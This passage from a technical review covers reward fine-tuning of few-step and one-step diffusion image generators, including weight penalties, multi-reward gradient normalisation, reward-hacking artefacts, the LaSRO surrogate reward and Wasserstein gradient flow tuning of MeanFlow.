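$$x_{k-1} = \alpha_{k-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{k-1}\left(\eta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k) + \sqrt{1-\eta^2}\;\epsilon\right).$$

With $\eta=1$ this is DDIM, and with $\eta=0$ the sampler replaces all the predicted noise with fresh noise. Three restraints take the place of the distillation loss:

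- **A weight penalty.** The loss includes $\lVert W_\theta - W_{\text{base}}\rVert^2$, the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Weight decay on LoRA weights, which Clark and colleagues used in DRaFT, has the same effect.
- **Random noise.** Training draws a new $\eta$ between 0 and 1 at every step, which varies the style and layout of the images that the generator has to improve. Users fix $\eta$ afterwards.
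- **Several rewards.** The gradient of each reward with respect to the image is divided by its own length before the gradients are added.

The last item automates the choice of weights, which Clark and colleagues made by looking at samples. With a plain weighted sum, the CLIP score did not reach a high value during training, and normalizing the gradients fixed this.

Combining several rewards should help because good images score well on all of them, while each scorer has different flaws. It is doubtful that the flaws differ in this way for HPSv2 and PickScore, which share a CLIP model. Still, the group reports that image quality improved with each added reward, and that HPSv2.1 alone gave oversaturated images even with the other restraints.

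Luo and colleagues trained four-step generators from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels without any training images, and report better visual quality and automatic scores than earlier methods that combine distillation with rewards. The paper's title overstates this result, because the pretrained model could already generate images and the weight penalty keeps the generator's weights close to the pretrained ones. They also write that a lack of randomness in the output is not necessarily a problem when prompts are detailed. On that view, mode collapse for a given prompt matters little, but it would matter to an artist who wants several versions of one idea.

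### What hacking looks like in a few-step generator

The artefacts differ by reward. Besides the noise from ImageReward, Li and colleagues saw muted colours from too much PickScore and the words of the prompt written into the picture from too much CLIP score. Large weights on ImageReward made Luo's one-step images look like paintings. Luo and colleagues point out repeated text and objects in the background of published samples from both earlier methods.

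Colour, texture and style also went wrong in many-step generators. Repeated background objects are a change in layout, and last-step training hardly affects layout. In a one-step generator, a single network call produces both the layout and the detail, so the reward gradient can change both. Nobody has tested whether this makes layout errors more common, and the evidence is only a handful of sample images.

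More steps may also make an artefact worse, because each step applies the same network again. For the student trained on ImageReward, FID worsened from 32.1 with two steps to 42.7 with four, while the HPSv2.1 score improved slightly.

### A learned reward for two-step generators

Policy gradients, which work well for many-step generators, run into trouble with two steps. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, identify three causes. A two-step consistency model jumps to a clean image, adds noise, and jumps again:

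$$x_0 = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(x_T, c) + Z,\; c\big),$$

leaving out scaling factors. The noise $Z$ is the only randomness after the start, so the sampler explores few alternatives. The second jump is deterministic and has no probability to raise, so a method like DDPO trains only the first. And each jump covers so much ground that a small change in its input can change the image drastically, which makes policy-gradient estimates very noisy. The group measured how steeply the output changes with the input and found that it grows with the noise level.

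The last problem also affects reward gradients, because the first jump's gradient has to pass through the Jacobian of the second. A two-step generator has only one such Jacobian, compared with 49 in a fifty-step chain.

Their method, LaSRO, trains a surrogate reward on latents and backpropagates through it. The surrogate consists of the encoder half of SDXL's denoising network and a small prediction head, which worked better than CLIP or BLIP. It is trained on pairs of images for the same prompt, ranked by the real reward, using the same pairwise loss as ImageReward. It learns only which image scores higher, while the proxy of Li and colleagues also learns how far apart the scores are. After pretraining, LaSRO alternates between improving the generator and retraining the surrogate on new images, because, as described earlier, surrogates can lose accuracy as the generator changes.

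Jia and colleagues used LaSRO to fine-tune a distilled version of SSD-1B with ImageReward and other rewards. They report that it beat variants of DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, which trained unstably or slowly on the same generators. LaSRO also works with non-differentiable rewards such as JPEG file size, because its surrogate reward supplies the gradient.

### Distribution matching with rewards, and video

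The divergence term in Diff-Instruct++ is a form of distribution matching distillation, which trains a student so that its noised images have the same distribution as the teacher's. Researchers are still developing ways to combine it with rewards. AdvDMD adds an adversarial reward to distribution matching, and *DualHeads* (October 2026) aims to produce a reward-tilted few-step generator with a simpler procedure. For video, T2V-Turbo adds rewards to consistency distillation, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes DOLLAR, which combines consistency and score distillation with a latent reward model.

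### Tuning a one-step generator without the reward's gradient

*Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Hwang, Han et al., 2026) fine-tunes MeanFlow without differentiating the reward. MeanFlow is a one-step generator that learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to image. The fine-tuning proceeds in rounds, each of which should bring the generator closer to a tilted target distribution without moving its images far from those of the previous round.

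Let $y$ be the old generator's image and $\hat y$ the new generator's image from the same noise. A second network $v$, similar to the discriminator in adversarial training, learns to tell reward-weighted old images from new ones. The two losses are

$$L_v = v(\hat y) - f^\circ(v(y))\,\frac{e^{b\,r(y)}}{M}, \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{2h} - v(\hat y).$$

The function $f^\circ$ depends on the choice of divergence, $M$ is the running average of $e^{b\,r}$, and $h$ sets how far a round may move the images. The strength $b$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the tilted distribution.

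The method uses the reward only as a scalar weight on old images. The generator still receives a pathwise gradient, but from $v$ instead of the reward model, so the method resembles training on a surrogate more than a policy gradient. After each round, the new generator replaces the old one as the reference, which compounds the tilt, as in FlowAWR.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the group rewarded large JPEG files:

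| Reward strength $b$ | File size (KB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 57.0 |

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the new method raised the same reward from 31.0 to 46.7, but the FID worsened from 3.4 to 27.6. DPO raised the reward less, to 37.9, and had a worse FID of 32.9. When the reward was similarity to the word "red", the new method raised it from 12.8 to 18.0 and DPO raised it to 16.0, but the new method's FID was about twice as high, at 59.7 against 30.5.

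Hwang and colleagues argue that the FID has to rise because the target lies far from the original images. This is partly true, since a generator that produces only red things should differ from one that produces everything, but it also means the FID can't separate the intended change from damage. Their evidence against mode collapse comes mainly from a two-dimensional test, in which their method found all eight clusters of a target distribution and the baselines did not.

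None of their baselines used a reward gradient, even for differentiable rewards, and they did not test text-to-image generation. The results therefore show that one-step generators can learn from a reward without its gradient, but not how much speed or quality the gradient would have added.
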